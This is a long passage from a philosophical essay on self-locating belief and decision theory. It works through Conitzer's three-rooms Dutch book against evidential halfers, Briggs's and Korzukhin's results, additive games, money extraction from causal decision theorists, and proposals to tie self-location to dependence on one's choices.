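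The change in her credence also shows the double counting. On Sunday she thinks Opposite has probability 1/2. Seeing white raises it to 2/3, because an Opposite world always contains a white room, while a Grey world contains one only half the time. This increase already reflects that she gets twice as many chances to bet in Opposite worlds. If she then counts double winnings in those worlds because she bets there twice, she gives the second bet too much weight.

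An evidential thirder makes the same mistake in the ordinary Sleeping Beauty problem. Halfing prevents it there, but not in the three-room case, because the white room never appears more than once in a world and halfing therefore gives the same credences as thirding. Conitzer describes a causal thirder's view, on which an evidential halfer counts the effects of her act too many times and also gives too little credence to worlds where her present situation recurs. These two mistakes cancel when every similar decision point is indistinguishable from the present one, but only the first remains when some of them look different.

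### How large the gap is

The same analysis works for other stakes. Let L be what she loses by accepting in a Grey world, and let g be what she gains from each accepted bet in an Opposite world. In the white room, an evidential decision theorist accepts when

$$\tfrac23 \times 2g - \tfrac13 L > 0, \quad \text{that is, when } L < 4g.$$

Judged in advance, the policy of accepting is worthwhile only when

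$$\tfrac12 \times 2g - \tfrac12 L > 0, \quad \text{that is, when } L < 2g.$$

A causal decision theorist also accepts only when L is below 2g, because she compares ⅔ × g with ⅓ × L. Whenever L is between 2g and 4g, the evidential decision theorist accepts a bet that she would have ruled out on Sunday. Here g is 9 and L is 24, which falls within the range of 18 to 36.

Throughout this range, a bookie can guarantee himself a profit by adding a suitable bet on Sunday. Suppose that the Sunday bet wins her x if the coin lands Grey and loses her y if it lands Opposite. She will buy it if x is greater than y. She will lose overall in a Grey world if x is less than L, and in an Opposite world if y is greater than 2g. The bookie therefore needs two numbers such that

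$$2g < y < x < L,$$

and he can always find them. With the stakes above, the four numbers are 18, 20, 22 and 24.

Her choice in the white room may be imperfect evidence about her choice in the black room. Let d be her probability of accepting in the black room given that she accepts in the white room, minus that probability given that she refuses in the white room. Accepting in the white room then adds g(1 + d) to her expected winnings in an Opposite world, and she accepts when L is below 2g(1 + d). This threshold rises from 2g, which a causal decision theorist also uses, when there is no evidential connection (d = 0) to 4g when the connection is perfect (d = 1).

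At the original stakes, she accepts if d is greater than 1/3. Conitzer mentions someone who is only 99% confident that she chooses alike in the two rooms. For her, d is 0.98 and accepting is worth +3.88, so she still accepts the Dutch book. Even if d is much smaller, she will accept a bet that she should have refused at some stakes between 2g and 2g(1 + d). The range of stakes that a bookie can exploit shrinks as d falls, but it disappears only when d is 0, meaning that her choice in one room is no evidence about her choice in the other.

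### When evidential and ex ante verdicts agree

EDT can still choose correctly when a controlled point is not a candidate location, as the twins in red and blue shoes show. Both cells exist in every world that either twin considers possible, so a twin who learns the colour of her own shoes still considers every world in which her sister must choose. An evidential twin stays silent, as the best policy requires.

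Cooper and colleagues use the coloured shoes case to show that CDT can miss the ex ante optimal policy when an agent's decision is correlated with the decisions of someone she knows she is not. They add that such a mismatch can be a problem for EDT too, and cite the three-room case. But EDT goes wrong only if there is also a world that contains a controlled point but not the agent's present observation. BG is such a world for Beauty in the white room.

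This suggests a condition under which the two verdicts must agree. Suppose that chance alone determines which world is actual and what Beauty observes in it. Let V(A) be the ex ante value of performing act A at every controlled point, let u(W, A) be her payoff in world W if she does so, and let I be her present observation. For an evidential halfer,

$$V(A) = P(I)\,EU_e(A \mid I) + \sum_{W:\,N(W,I)=0} P(W)\,u(W,A).$$

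Here P(I) is the prior probability of the worlds that contain I, and the final sum covers the worlds that do not. If every world containing a controlled point also contains the present observation, then no world in the final sum contains a controlled point. Her payoff in those worlds does not depend on her choice, so the sum is the same for every act. P(I) is also the same for every act, so the act with the highest evidential value also has the highest ex ante value.

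The ordinary Sleeping Beauty problem satisfies this condition because Beauty wakes in both worlds and cannot distinguish her wakings, but the three-room case violates it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the omitted worlds may matter too little to change the decision. For example, if Beauty stood to lose only 10 in a Grey world, she should accept bet 2 on either calculation, and if she stood to lose 40, she should refuse it on either. The condition is sufficient only given halfing, since an evidential thirder can go wrong even when her calculation omits no world.

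The post *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* gives a stricter pair of conditions for EDT with halfing to be ex ante optimal. First, the agents who act as a given agent does must be exactly those who share her epistemic situation. Second, she must care about their payoffs as much as her own. The three-room case violates the first condition, because Beauty acts the same way in the black room without having the same evidence. The case of the twins with coloured shoes also violates it, yet an evidential agent there still follows the best policy. Whether an evidential agent does so depends on whether her evidence excludes a world in which the correlated choice has something at stake.

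How much harm the omission does depends on how probable the excluded worlds were. Suppose a second Beauty goes through the whole experiment at the same time with her own pair of coins. The two pool their winnings and decide alike, and neither can tell which of them she is. An evidential halfer who sees white can now exclude only the case in which both experiments come out BG, which had a probability of 1/16. In advance, accepting is worth −6 to the pair, and in the excluded case it loses them 48. If v is the value of accepting once she has seen white, then

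$$-6 = \tfrac{15}{16}\,v + \tfrac{1}{16}\times(-48),$$

so v is −3.2 and she refuses. With a single experiment, the white walls excluded a quarter of the prior probability, and this was enough to turn a bad bet into an apparently good one.

### Why Briggs's proof does not cover the case

Briggs's proof that evidential halfers are immune to Dutch books assumes that Beauty has the same information at every waking. When her observations can differ, she may also expect some winnings from bets that she accepts on other observations. Conitzer calls this amount c. If she accepts a bet with net payout X(W) on observation I, she expects a total of

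$$N(W,I)\,X(W) + c$$

in world W, and if she refuses, she expects c.

If her present choice is no evidence about the other observations, c is the same in both cases and cancels. An evidential halfer then accepts when the sum of P(W)N(W, I)X(W) is positive, which is also the causal thirder's test. For bet 2 in the white room, the sum is ¼ × (9 + 9 − 24) = −1.5, so she refuses.

If her choice in the white room is evidence about the black room, c depends on what she chooses. In WO and BO, it is 9 if she accepts and 0 if she refuses. In WG it is 0 either way, because there is no black room. The terms no longer cancel, and accepting adds another 9 in each of the Opposite worlds, so the sum becomes ¼ × (18 + 18 − 24) = +3 and she accepts. Briggs did consider Technicolor Beauty, but only after discussing Dutch books, as an example of how irrelevant information can shift a halfer's credences.

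The proof has another gap, unrelated to evidential reasoning. Briggs relies on Teller's theorem about people who bet once in each world, and the blog post *Self-locating belief and diachronic Dutch Books* points out that this theorem applies only if the propositions such a person might learn are mutually exclusive. "This room is white" and "this room is black" are mutually exclusive, but a halfer's credences about worlds depend only on whether a white room, or a black room, exists at some point. Both of those propositions are true in each of WO and BO, so they are not mutually exclusive.

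The post gives a Dutch book that exploits the overlap. An agent gives credence 1/2 to world w₁ and 1/4 to each of w₂ and w₃. She knows that she will learn either E, which is true somewhere in w₁ and somewhere in w₂, or E′, which is true somewhere in w₁ and somewhere in w₃. Beforehand, she considers it fair to lose 3 in w₁ and win 3 otherwise. Whichever she learns, halfing then raises her credence in w₁ to 2/3, so she considers it fair to win 2 in w₁ and lose 4 otherwise. If she takes both bets, she loses 1 in every world.

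This agent makes the second bet only once in w₁, so a credence of 2/3 leads her to overvalue it whether she follows EDT or CDT. Beauty also has credence 2/3 in Opposite when she sees white. But she gets two chances to bet in an Opposite world, so the same credence leads her to the right decision if she follows CDT. She loses only if she also counts the bet in the other room.

### Two Beauties with a joint account

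Conitzer gives another version in which nobody forgets anything, so memory loss is not the cause. It has two Beauties, who think alike and cannot communicate. One wakes only if there is a white room and the other only if there is a black room, and each knows which she is. With probability 1/4 only the white-room Beauty wakes, with probability 1/4 only the black-room Beauty wakes, and with probability 1/2 both wake on Monday, in separate rooms.

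The two Beauties share an account and both want it to hold as much as possible. On Sunday each buys half of bet 1. Her half wins 11 if only one of them wakes and loses 10 if both do. The bookies then offer bet 2 to each Beauty who wakes. It wins her 9 if both are awake and loses her 24 otherwise.

| | Only white-room Beauty wakes (1/4) | Both wake (1/2) | Only black-room Beauty wakes (1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
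| Both halves of bet 1 | +22 | −20 | +22 |
| White-room Beauty's bet 2 | −24 | +9 | no offer |
| Black-room Beauty's bet 2 | no offer | +9 | −24 |
| Total | −2 | −2 | −2 |

When the white-room Beauty wakes, she rules out the case in which only the other Beauty wakes. Ordinary conditioning gives her a credence of 2/3 that both are awake. She takes her own acceptance as evidence that her counterpart accepts too, so she values bet 2 at ⅔ × 18 − ⅓ × 24 = +4. She accepts, and so does the other Beauty if woken, so the account loses 2 whatever happens.

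Each Beauty knows who and where she is and is unsure only whether the other is awake, so this version does not depend on any disputed rule for self-locating belief. The joint account is essential, however, because if each Beauty cared only about her own winnings, the white-room Beauty would value bet 2 at ⅔ × 9 − ⅓ × 24 = −2 and refuse it, even if she were certain that her counterpart would choose as she did.

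Conitzer uses two bookies, who also share an account and each wake with one of the Beauties, because a single bookie who dealt with both would know more than either Beauty. It is less clear that a sure loss counts against a person's rationality when two people incur it together than when one person does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who each reason well by causal standards can both end up worse off than they needed to be. But those players have conflicting interests, whereas the two Beauties want exactly the same thing.

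### The same Dutch book with mathematical proofs

In 2026 a participant in an online forum built a nearly identical Dutch book using mathematical proofs instead of coloured rooms, and another pointed out the match with the two Beauties. Many copies of an agent exist across a large universe. Half of them try to prove one mathematical statement and half try to prove another. The statements are independent, each has a probability of 1/2, and the copies succeed whenever their statement is true. All of them bet on whether both statements are true. Each cares about the copies' total winnings and expects copies who have proved the other statement to bet as she does.

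Before starting work, each copy accepts a bet that loses her 1 if both statements are true and wins her 1.1 if only her own is true. If her own statement is false, she neither wins nor loses. The other two outcomes each have probability 1/4, so the bet has an expected value of +0.025 for her. If she then proves her statement, the bookie offers her a second bet, which wins her 0.7 if both statements are true and loses her 1.2 if only hers is true.

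A copy who has proved the first statement gives the second a probability of 1/2. If the second is true, the copies working on it have proved it and face the same offer, so twice as many copies bet as when it is false. For every pair of copies, one working on each statement, she values accepting at ½ × 1.4 − ½ × 1.2 = +0.1, so she accepts. Over the two bets, she loses 0.3 if both statements are true, loses 0.1 if only hers is true, and breaks even if hers is false. She can never make a net gain, though unlike the Beauties she does not lose in every case.

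Her proof of the first statement rules out the case where only the second is true, in which the copies who proved the second would lose their bets. She therefore counts those copies' winnings when both statements are true but not their losses when only the second is. If she took her choice as evidence only about copies who had proved the same statement as she had, she would value the second bet at ½ × 0.7 − ½ × 1.2 = −0.25 for each of them, and refuse it. The same problem would arise if the copies tested two independent physical hypotheses by experiment instead of looking for proofs.

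## The view that evidential reasoning is at fault

Halfers and thirders agree about Beauty's credences in the white room, so if she has made a mistake, the natural place to look for it is the step from those credences to her decision. Conitzer concludes that EDT is the source of the mistake, and he also explains why EDT does well in the ordinary Sleeping Beauty problem.

### Two errors that cancel

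Suppose Beauty has observation I and considers a bet with net payout X(W). Let M(W) be the number of times in world W that she faces this bet and decides as she does now, whatever the walls look like. Let N(W, I) be the number of those times when she also has observation I. A causal thirder gives the payout in W a weight proportional to P(W)N(W, I). An evidential halfer gives it a weight proportional to P(W)M(W), as long as I occurs in W. The evidential halfer's weight is M/N times the causal thirder's.

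A causal thirder finds two mistakes in her reasoning, and both affect the ratio. The M comes from EDT, which credits her decision about one bet with the results of all M bets, although she decides each of the others separately and will count it again then. The division by N comes from halfing, which gives a world no extra credence for containing N points that could be the present one.

In the ordinary problem, M and N are both 2 after Tails, so the ratio is 1. In the white room, N is 1 but M is 2 in WO and BO, so she gives both worlds twice the weight that a causal thirder does.

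By contrast, if we weight a causal thirder's valuation in each of the two rooms by the probability of seeing that room, the results add up to the ex ante value. Her white-room calculation leaves out the loss in BG, along with everything else that happens in black rooms, but she counts all of it when she is in a black room.

### Games made of separate bets

Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proves that this works for a class of decisions he calls additive games. (De se beliefs are beliefs about oneself, including one's own location.) A game is additive if chance alone determines how often Beauty wakes and what she observes each time, and if the effect of her act at one waking on her total payout doesn't depend on what she does at the others. A series of separate bets is additive, but the absent-minded driver's journey is not, because his choice at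 the first exit determines whether he reaches the second.

In an additive game, the total payout in a world is a constant plus one term for each waking. Write π_v(a) for what act a contributes at waking v, and W_v for the world that contains v. Apart from the constants, the ex ante value of a policy that prescribes act a_I on observation I is

$$\sum_I \sum_{v \in I} P(W_v)\,\pi_v(a_I).$$

When a thirder observes I, her credence in each waking v that fits it is proportional to P(W_v). If she follows CDT, she therefore picks the act that maximises the inner sum for I. The sums for different observations do not affect one another, so she maximises the whole sum by doing this for each observation.

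Unlike Briggs's proof, this one allows Beauty's observations to vary. It also protects her from Dutch books made of separate bets, provided she knows in advance which bet goes with which observation. A policy that guaranteed a loss would be worse than refusing every bet, so she would not follow it.

A causal halfer has no such guarantee, as Hitchcock's Dutch book shows. Switching to EDT protects her from that Dutch book, but it does not protect her in a simpler additive game than the three rooms, which Conitzer describes. A three-sided coin lands Heads, Tails or Edge with equal probability. After Heads, Beauty wakes once, with observation A. After Tails, she wakes once, with observation B. After Edge, she wakes twice, once with each observation. Left pays 3 after Heads or Tails and nothing after Edge. Right pays 2 at each waking after Edge and nothing otherwise.

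Always going Left is worth ⅔ × 3 = 2 in advance, and always going Right is worth ⅓ × 4 = 4/3. Suppose Beauty wakes with observation A and gives Heads and Edge a credence of 1/2 each. As an evidential halfer who expects to choose alike on both observations, she values Left at ½ × 3 = 1.5 and Right at ½ × 4 = 2. She therefore goes Right, and would do the same on observation B. Her calculation on A leaves out Tails, where going Right means missing the 3 she would get by going Left. A causal decision theorist values Right at ½ × 2 = 1 and goes Left.

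Conitzer does not think the theorem settles the matter. Beauty might say that once she is awake, she should maximise her expected payout by her present beliefs, and that the ex ante value no longer matters to her. He also chose additive games because Beauty does not need to coordinate with herself at other wakings in them, and such coordination is difficult for causal reasoning to handle.

### Whether halfing is defensible anyway

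An evidential decision theorist needs halfing, since thirding would make her count the wakings twice in the ordinary problem. Any independent objection to halfing is therefore a problem for her. *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule* (Conitzer 2015) gives one. Experimenters toss two fair coins on Sunday and wake Beauty on both Monday and Tuesday. On Monday they show her how the first coin landed, and on Tuesday, after she has forgotten Monday, they show her how the second landed. She cannot tell the coins or the days apart.

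Suppose she sees Heads. It seems obvious that her credence that the two coins landed the same way should be 1/2, because the result of one fair coin is no evidence about whether another matches it. But a halfer rules out only the world with two Tails and keeps the other three equally likely. The coins match in just one of those, so her credence falls to 1/3. It would also have fallen to 1/3 if she had seen Tails. A thirder counts two Heads wakings in the world with two Heads and one in each mixed world, which gives 1/2.

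The halfer is thus certain on Sunday that her credence will be 1/3, although it is then 1/2. This violates the Reflection Principle, which many halfers cite in support of their view. Conitzer strengthens the objection by having the experimenter tell her the day a little later. Two worlds then remain, and her credence returns to 1/2 whichever day it is. She can foresee this change too, and she neither sleeps nor forgets anything while waiting to be told.

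If she treats her present waking as a random draw, the rule that met Pittard's objection, her credence would return to 1/2. But suppose the experimenter lets her sleep through any day whose coin lands Tails. Then even this rule gives 1/3. So her credence on seeing Heads depends on whether she would have been awake if the day's coin had landed Tails, although she can see that it landed Heads. A thirder's credence is 1/2 in both cases.

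Michael Titelbaum found a related embarrassment. His version of the problem adds a second toss on Tuesday, which has no effect on Beauty. A double halfer who splits her Tails credence evenly gives 1/2 to its being Monday and the coin landing Heads, and 1/4 to its being Tuesday. Since Tuesday's toss is fair, her credence that today's toss lands Heads is 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, while a thirder's is 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. Joel Pust accepted the result for double halfers but denied that it embarrasses them in particular. Ackermans (2025), in *A double-halfer embarrassment*, replies that thirders need not be embarrassed, whereas double halfers must let the known chance guide their credence about Monday's toss but not about today's.

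An evidential halfer may answer that odd credences do no harm if she still acts well. In the two-coin case, whether she does depends on what her choice is evidence for. Suppose that at every waking she can take a bet that wins 15 if the coins match and loses 10 if they do not. Always accepting is worth ½ × 30 − ½ × 20 = +5 in advance. If her choice on seeing Heads is evidence only about other wakings on which she sees Heads, she values accepting at ⅓ × 30 − ⅔ × 10, or about +3.3, and rightly accepts. If it is also evidence about wakings on which she sees Tails, the losses where the coins differ double, the value drops to about −3.3, and she refuses a good bet. Here the world she leaves out, two Tails, is one where she would have won, so the omission can make her too cautious as well as too bold.

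### Bad policies that causal reasoning leaves in place

Outside additive games, a causal thirder can end up with a lower payoff than the best one available. Suppose the absent-minded driver gets 1 for leaving at the first exit, 0 for leaving at the second and 2 for missing both. He should always continue. But if he is a causal thirder who expects to leave at any exit he reaches, he is sure that he is at the first one and that continuing would lead him to leave at the second and get 0. So he leaves and gets 1. An evidential halfer compares leaving at every exit with continuing at every exit, and continues.

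The same causal thirder could settle into an even worse policy, that of continuing with probability 1/4. He then gives credence 4/5 to being at the first exit. Leaving is worth 4/5 × 1 = 4/5, and continuing is worth 4/5 × 1/2 + 1/5 × 2 = 4/5. Since these are equal, he has no reason to change, although the policy's ex ante value is only 7/8.

One defence of CDT is that a causal thirder who plans to continue at every exit will not change his mind on the way, whereas the evidential decision theorist in the white room abandons the best plan she could have made on Sunday. This seems a worse fault than failing to find a good plan in the first place.

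This defence assumes that the agent can randomise. In Three Awakenings, another of Conitzer's examples, Beauty cannot. She wakes three times for certain and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if twice and $100 if three times. She is convinced that she presses the same button at the other two wakings as at this one. Whichever button that is, pressing Right now raises her payout, from $200 to $300 if the other two presses are Left and from nothing to $100 if they are Right. A causal decision theorist therefore presses Right every time and gets $100, while an evidential one presses Left every time and gets $200.

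With a randomising device, Beauty could do better still by pressing Right about 15% of the time, which would earn her about $221 on average. Causal reasoning would let her keep to that policy, but it would also let her go on pressing Right every time.

The example involves no coin, so halfers and thirders have nothing to disagree about. Conitzer takes it as a warning against judging credences by payouts. He adds a biased coin that leaves the game unchanged 99% of the time and otherwise makes each press of Left worth $100. A causal decision theorist who swaps the two probabilities presses Left and averages $201, while one who gets them right averages $99.

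In *A Dutch book for CDT thirders*, Korzukhin (2020) argues that causal thirders are also open to a sure loss, in a generalised version of the Sleeping Beauty problem. Given Conitzer's theorem, the scenario must break one of the conditions on additive games or on the bets offered in them. According to Korzukhin, the loss arises because CDT lets the agent's decision depend on the values of outcomes she knows to be impossible.

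Three Awakenings illustrates the complaint. Beauty can get $300 only by pressing Right exactly once, and she is certain she will not do that, yet the $300 is part of what makes Right look better. Lowering every payout by $200 also turns the game into a sure loss. Her comparisons stay the same, so she presses Right three times and loses $100, when pressing Left throughout would have cost her nothing.

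Korzukhin combines this Dutch book with earlier ones. With Hitchcock's, it counts against CDT however the agent forms her credences, and with Briggs's, it counts against thirding whichever decision theory she follows. The second result seems to favour halfing, and would give Zhang's defence of halfing the reason it lacked to reject causal thirding. But Conitzer's three rooms example undermines this argument by elimination. Hitchcock's Dutch book works against causal halfers and Conitzer's works against evidential ones, so the same reasoning would count against halfing too. Since every pairing of a decision theory with halfing or thirding then has a Dutch book against it, the existence of a Dutch book cannot decide between them.

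A causalist can then question whether every sure loss reveals irrationality. The blog post *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* does so for a causal decision theorist who loses money when paired with another. Opening her box was rational, because leaving it closed would have meant an expected loss of $15. According to the post, a Dutch book is supposed to expose an inconsistency in what the agent values, and this one does not. A causalist can say the same about the lowered version of Three Awakenings, where pressing Left now would turn a loss of $100 into a loss of $200, given that Beauty presses Right at the other two wakings. But this reply is more convincing when the other choices belong to someone else, and Beauty makes all three herself, for the same purpose.

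### Paying for an expected loss

That reply is not available in a case from Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021). A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not take. Both think her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box he takes holds the money with probability 1/4, so he loses 25 cents on average by buying, and an evidential decision theorist therefore buys neither.

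A causal decision theorist treats the contents as settled. Let p₁ and p₂ be his credences that the seller predicted he would take the first box and the second. He then thinks the first box is full with probability 1 − p₁ and the second with probability 1 − p₂. Since p₁ and p₂ add up to at most 1, these two probabilities add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least 1/2. He expects to gain at least ½ × 3 − 1 = 0.50 from buying that box, so he buys it. After buying it, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

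To turn this into a sure loss, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and, on Monday, offers to call off Tuesday's sale of the boxes for 20 cents. The buyer knows he would buy a box if the sale went ahead and expects he would lose 25 cents by doing so, so he pays. He could have refused both offers at no cost.

Refusing would have left the buyer with exactly what he had, whatever the boxes contain, so he can't defend buying by saying that he would have done worse by refusing. The seller doesn't need to be very accurate either. If she were right only 60% of the time, she could put in $2.25 instead of $3. The buyer would still value one of the boxes at 12.5 cents or more above its price, and would still lose 10 cents on average.

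Causalists also reply that no seller can predict a buyer who tosses a coin. But CDT does not require him to toss one, and a seller who sees him reach for a coin could empty both boxes. Another reply is that people's choices may reasonably change with their situation. In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist would pay before the prediction to bind herself to one box, but afterwards she takes both because she can no longer influence the contents. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this defence in Newcomb's problem, but no comparable change happens between Monday and Tuesday.

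A causalist could also amend the theory. If on Tuesday the buyer followed the plan he would have made on Monday, he would keep his 20 cents but still buy a box. He would do better to use more than one set of probabilities and judge each purchase by the set least favourable to it. He would then buy nothing, and would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

The case, which Conitzer helped to write, does not affect his theorem, because additive games contain no predictors. But it weakens the argument that we should follow CDT because EDT fails in the three rooms.

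### Restricting EDT to the environment

At the end of his paper on the three rooms, Conitzer suggests that a person might still reason evidentially about her environment, but only causally about other choices like her own. His Dutch book does not seem to apply when an act is evidence about a brain lesion or a predictor's decision. However, he doubts that anyone can draw this distinction coherently.

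One difficulty is that the agent's choice may depend on how the predictor works. If the predictor runs an exact copy of her, the copy makes a choice, so on this proposal she should ignore the evidence her act gives about that choice. If the predictor reaches the same accuracy with a brain scan, she should take the evidence into account. She would then take one box when the predictor uses a scan and perhaps two when it runs a copy, although her act is equally good evidence about the million in both cases. She would also have to confess against a twin whom she can tell apart from herself, as a causal decision theorist does, but take one box against a predictor that is no better informed about her than the twin is.

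The restriction may not even remove the original problem. In a variant of the three rooms case, Beauty never decides in the black room. A machine that has scanned her brain predicts what she would do in the white room and makes the same choice for her whenever the walls are black. The machine is as much a part of her environment as Newcomb's predictor is. Yet when she sees white walls, accepting is still evidence that she wins twice in WO and BO, she has still ruled out BG, and she still values bet 2 at +4. If the machine is accurate and she bought bet 1 on Sunday, she loses 2 overall in every world. This isn't strictly a Dutch book, because she does not accept the machine's bets herself, but she again does what she would have ruled out on Sunday. She could avoid this loss by ignoring the evidence her choice gives about machines that predict her, but then she would have no reason to take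 one box in Newcomb's problem.

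## The view that self-locating belief should follow dependence

Beauty could suppose that she might be the machine, instead of ignoring the evidence her choice gives about it. When she sees white walls and considers bet 2, her candidate locations are white-room wakings, but her controlled points also include whatever settles the bet in the black room. She could remove this difference without changing her decision theory by giving some credence to being at each point that depends on her choice.

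Caspar Oesterheld proposed a view of this kind in *A behaviorist approach to building phenomenological bridges*, an essay that Johannes Treutlein (2017) shared on an online forum. Oesterheld suggested that an agent should identify with everything in the world that is perfectly correlated with her. He thought this might also deal with Conitzer's Dutch book, but he proposed it for a different reason, which the post *Naturalized induction* explains. An agent who is part of the physical world has to work out which things in a description of that world are her. A world of rocks contains no agents, but there seems to be no general test for whether a physical process carries out a particular decision procedure.

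The answer can affect what she should do. In one of the post's examples, two possible worlds each contain an agent in a room with a button, and the two agents are similar and want the same things. Pressing the button gains 1 in the first world and loses 50 in the second. The agent is sure that if the first world is actual, she is the agent in it. If she thinks she is equally likely to be the agent in the second, pressing is worth ½ × 1 − ½ × 50 = −24.5, so she doesn't press, whether she follows EDT or CDT. If she thinks she could not be that agent, she concludes that the second world isn't actual, and presses. For Beauty in the white room, BG is like this second world.

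Causal decision theorists rely on such identifications even more. As *Naturalized induction* points out, they give no weight to correlation, so they take another point's choice into account only if they think they might be at that point. Cooper and colleagues attribute causal decision theory's failure in the case of the twins with coloured shoes to a mismatch between the entities an agent thinks she might be and the entities whose policies depend on hers.

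### The three rooms with a different reference class

One way to remove the mismatch is to choose a suitable reference class, the set of situations from which an agent reasons as if chance had picked out her own. Let R(W) be the number of wakings in world W that belong to the class. When she observes I, her credence in W is

$$Cr(W \mid I) = \frac{P(W)\,N(W,I)/R(W)}{\sum_{W'} P(W')\,N(W',I)/R(W')},$$

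where the sum covers the worlds that contain a member of the class. If the class contains only wakings with observation I, then R equals N wherever I occurs, and the rule is ordinary halfing.

Suppose the class contains the wakings in white and black rooms, where Beauty faces bet 2. WG has one such waking, so in that world she was certain to see white. WO and BO each have two, so in those worlds she had an even chance of seeing white. When she sees white, her credences are therefore 1/2 in WG and 1/4 in each of the others. If she follows EDT, accepting is worth ½ × 18 − ½ × 24 = −3, which is its ex ante value, so she refuses.

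A narrower or a wider class would not have helped:

| Reference class | Credence in WG, WO, BO | Evidential value of accepting |
|---|---|---|
| White wakings | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | +4 |
| White and black wakings | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | −3 |
| All wakings | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | +4 |

If every world contains a member of the class, her valuations of a policy, averaged over everything she might observe, must equal its ex ante value. When the class contains only the white and black wakings, the two possible observations are symmetrical, so she values accepting at −3 on each. Adding the grey wakings leaves the average at −3, but the average now includes the grey room, where she has no decision to make and knows that the policy has cost or will cost her 24. Her valuations in the other two rooms must therefore be above −3, which is too high.

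The same approach works in the game with the three-sided coin, where Beauty went Right although going Left was better. If both observations are in the class, observation A gives her a credence of 2/3 in Heads and 1/3 in Edge. Left is then worth 2 and Right 4/3, the same values as in advance.

The view works less well without symmetry. Suppose accepting in a Grey world loses her 4 if Monday's room was white and 44 if it was black. The ex ante value is still −3, but she now values accepting at ½ × 18 − ½ × 4 = +7 in the white room and ½ × 18 − ½ × 44 = −13 in the black room. If she still takes each choice as a reliable sign of the other, then in the white room she favours a policy she would reject in advance. She can tell from the white walls that the loss of 44 won't happen, and the reference class does not make her take that loss into account.

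She could go further and ignore the colour altogether, treating every white and black waking as a candidate location whatever she sees. The case then has the same structure as the ordinary Sleeping Beauty problem, with one waking after Grey and two after Opposite. What she should do still depends on how she combines her credences with a decision theory:

| | Credence in Opposite | EDT value of accepting | CDT value of accepting |
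|---|---|---|---|
| Halfing | 1/2 | −3 | −7.5 |
| Thirding | 2/3 | +4 | −2 |

An evidential thirder still accepts the bad bet, because she counts the two wakings after Opposite twice. A causal halfer refuses it, but she would also refuse some good bets. If accepting lost her only 12 in a Grey world, a policy of accepting would be worth +3 in advance, but she would value accepting at ½ × 9 − ½ × 12 = −1.5. As in the ordinary problem, halfing must be combined with EDT and thirding with CDT.

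Choosing a better reference class also doesn't help an evidential thirder who still updates on colour. She gives each world extra weight in proportion to R(W), which cancels the formula's division by R(W), so her credences are the same for every class that contains the present observation.

### Twins in different shoes

For causal decision theorists, the proposal makes a difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Cooper and colleagues' version, the twins get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 5 and her sister gets nothing. The twin in red shoes knows which twin she is. If she follows CDT, she defects, because defecting gets her 2 more whatever her sister does.

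Now suppose she disregards the shoes and gives credence 1/2 to being each twin, while caring only about the payoff of the twin in red. If she is that twin, cooperating costs 2. If she is the twin in blue, cooperating raises her sister's payoff by 3, either from 0 to 3 or from 2 to 5. Cooperating is therefore better by

$$\tfrac12 \times 3 - \tfrac12 \times 2 = +\tfrac12,$$

and she cooperates for purely causal reasons.

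This result depends on what she cares about as well as on her credences. If she cared about whichever twin she turned out to be, cooperating would leave her 2 worse off in either cell, and she would defect. So two selfish twins who followed CDT would still defect even if they really could not tell which twin they were. The twin in red will cooperate only if she supposes that she might be her sister but keeps the interests she has as the twin in red.

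This is easier to accept when the other party is a simulation. Scott Aaronson, Radford Neal and others have suggested that an agent facing Newcomb's problem might be a simulation that the predictor is running. If her credence in this is ½ and she cares about the real agent's money, one-boxing is better by ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

Cooper and colleagues extend this to a predictor who is right three times in four. The predictor tosses a coin, fills the opaque box at random after Heads, and runs a simulation after Tails. A thirder gives credence 1/3 to each of three possibilities: being the real agent after Heads, the real agent after Tails, or the simulation. One-boxing is then better by about $332,667. Multiplying this by 3/2, the expected number of times she chooses, gives $499,000, the difference between the ex ante values of the two policies.

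Cooper and colleagues suggest that even when a predictor runs no simulation, the agent should perhaps identify with the prediction, because whether she might be something ought to depend only on how that thing behaves. This view would treat a predictor who scans her brain the same as one who copies her, which the restricted version of EDT had difficulty doing.

But behaviour may be the wrong test. *Naturalized induction* gives the example of merge sort and insertion sort, which put any list into the same order by quite different steps. Their outputs are perfectly correlated, yet if they had experiences, these could be very different. Someone wondering where she is may well care about that difference.

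Gary Drescher raised a related issue about timeless decision theory, in which a person chooses as if she were settling the result of every instance of her decision procedure. It seemed to him that the theory required her to identify with all those instances. He found this plausible for fairly exact copies and contrasted them with two people in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma who share a decision procedure only approximately.

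### Partial dependence

Oesterheld's proposal is seriously limited because it covers only perfect correlation. If Beauty is only 99% confident that she makes the same choice in the white and black rooms, the black wakings no longer count as places where she might be. Her credences go back to 1/3 each, she values bet 2 at +3.88, and the Dutch book works again. To avoid this, she needs a way to identify partly with a decision point. *Naturalized induction* notes that this is difficult because no single number can express how one thing depends on another.

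Cooper and colleagues describe the dependence with a function F. Suppose the agent has two possible acts and performs the first with probability p. Each part of the world that depends on her, which they call a dependant, then performs the corresponding act with probability F(p). For an exact copy, F(p) = p. For the predictor who is right three times in four, F(p) = ¼ + ½p, where p is the probability that she one-boxes and F(p) is the probability that the predictor fills the box.

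They ask whether she can always account for such a function by supposing that the dependant runs simulations of her. In their main example, one twin, Dorothea, makes the usual choice once. The other, Theodora, takes a drug that stops her forming memories and chooses on two separate wakings. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea thinks that if she herself cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate at each waking with probability

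$$F(p) = \tfrac16 + 2p^2 - \tfrac43 p^3.$$

Dorothea gets exactly this function by imagining that Theodora runs three simulations of her at each waking, copies the majority with probability 5/6, and otherwise does the opposite. Dorothea might then be at any of seven points, six of which are simulations. A thirder gives credence 6/7 to being in a simulation.

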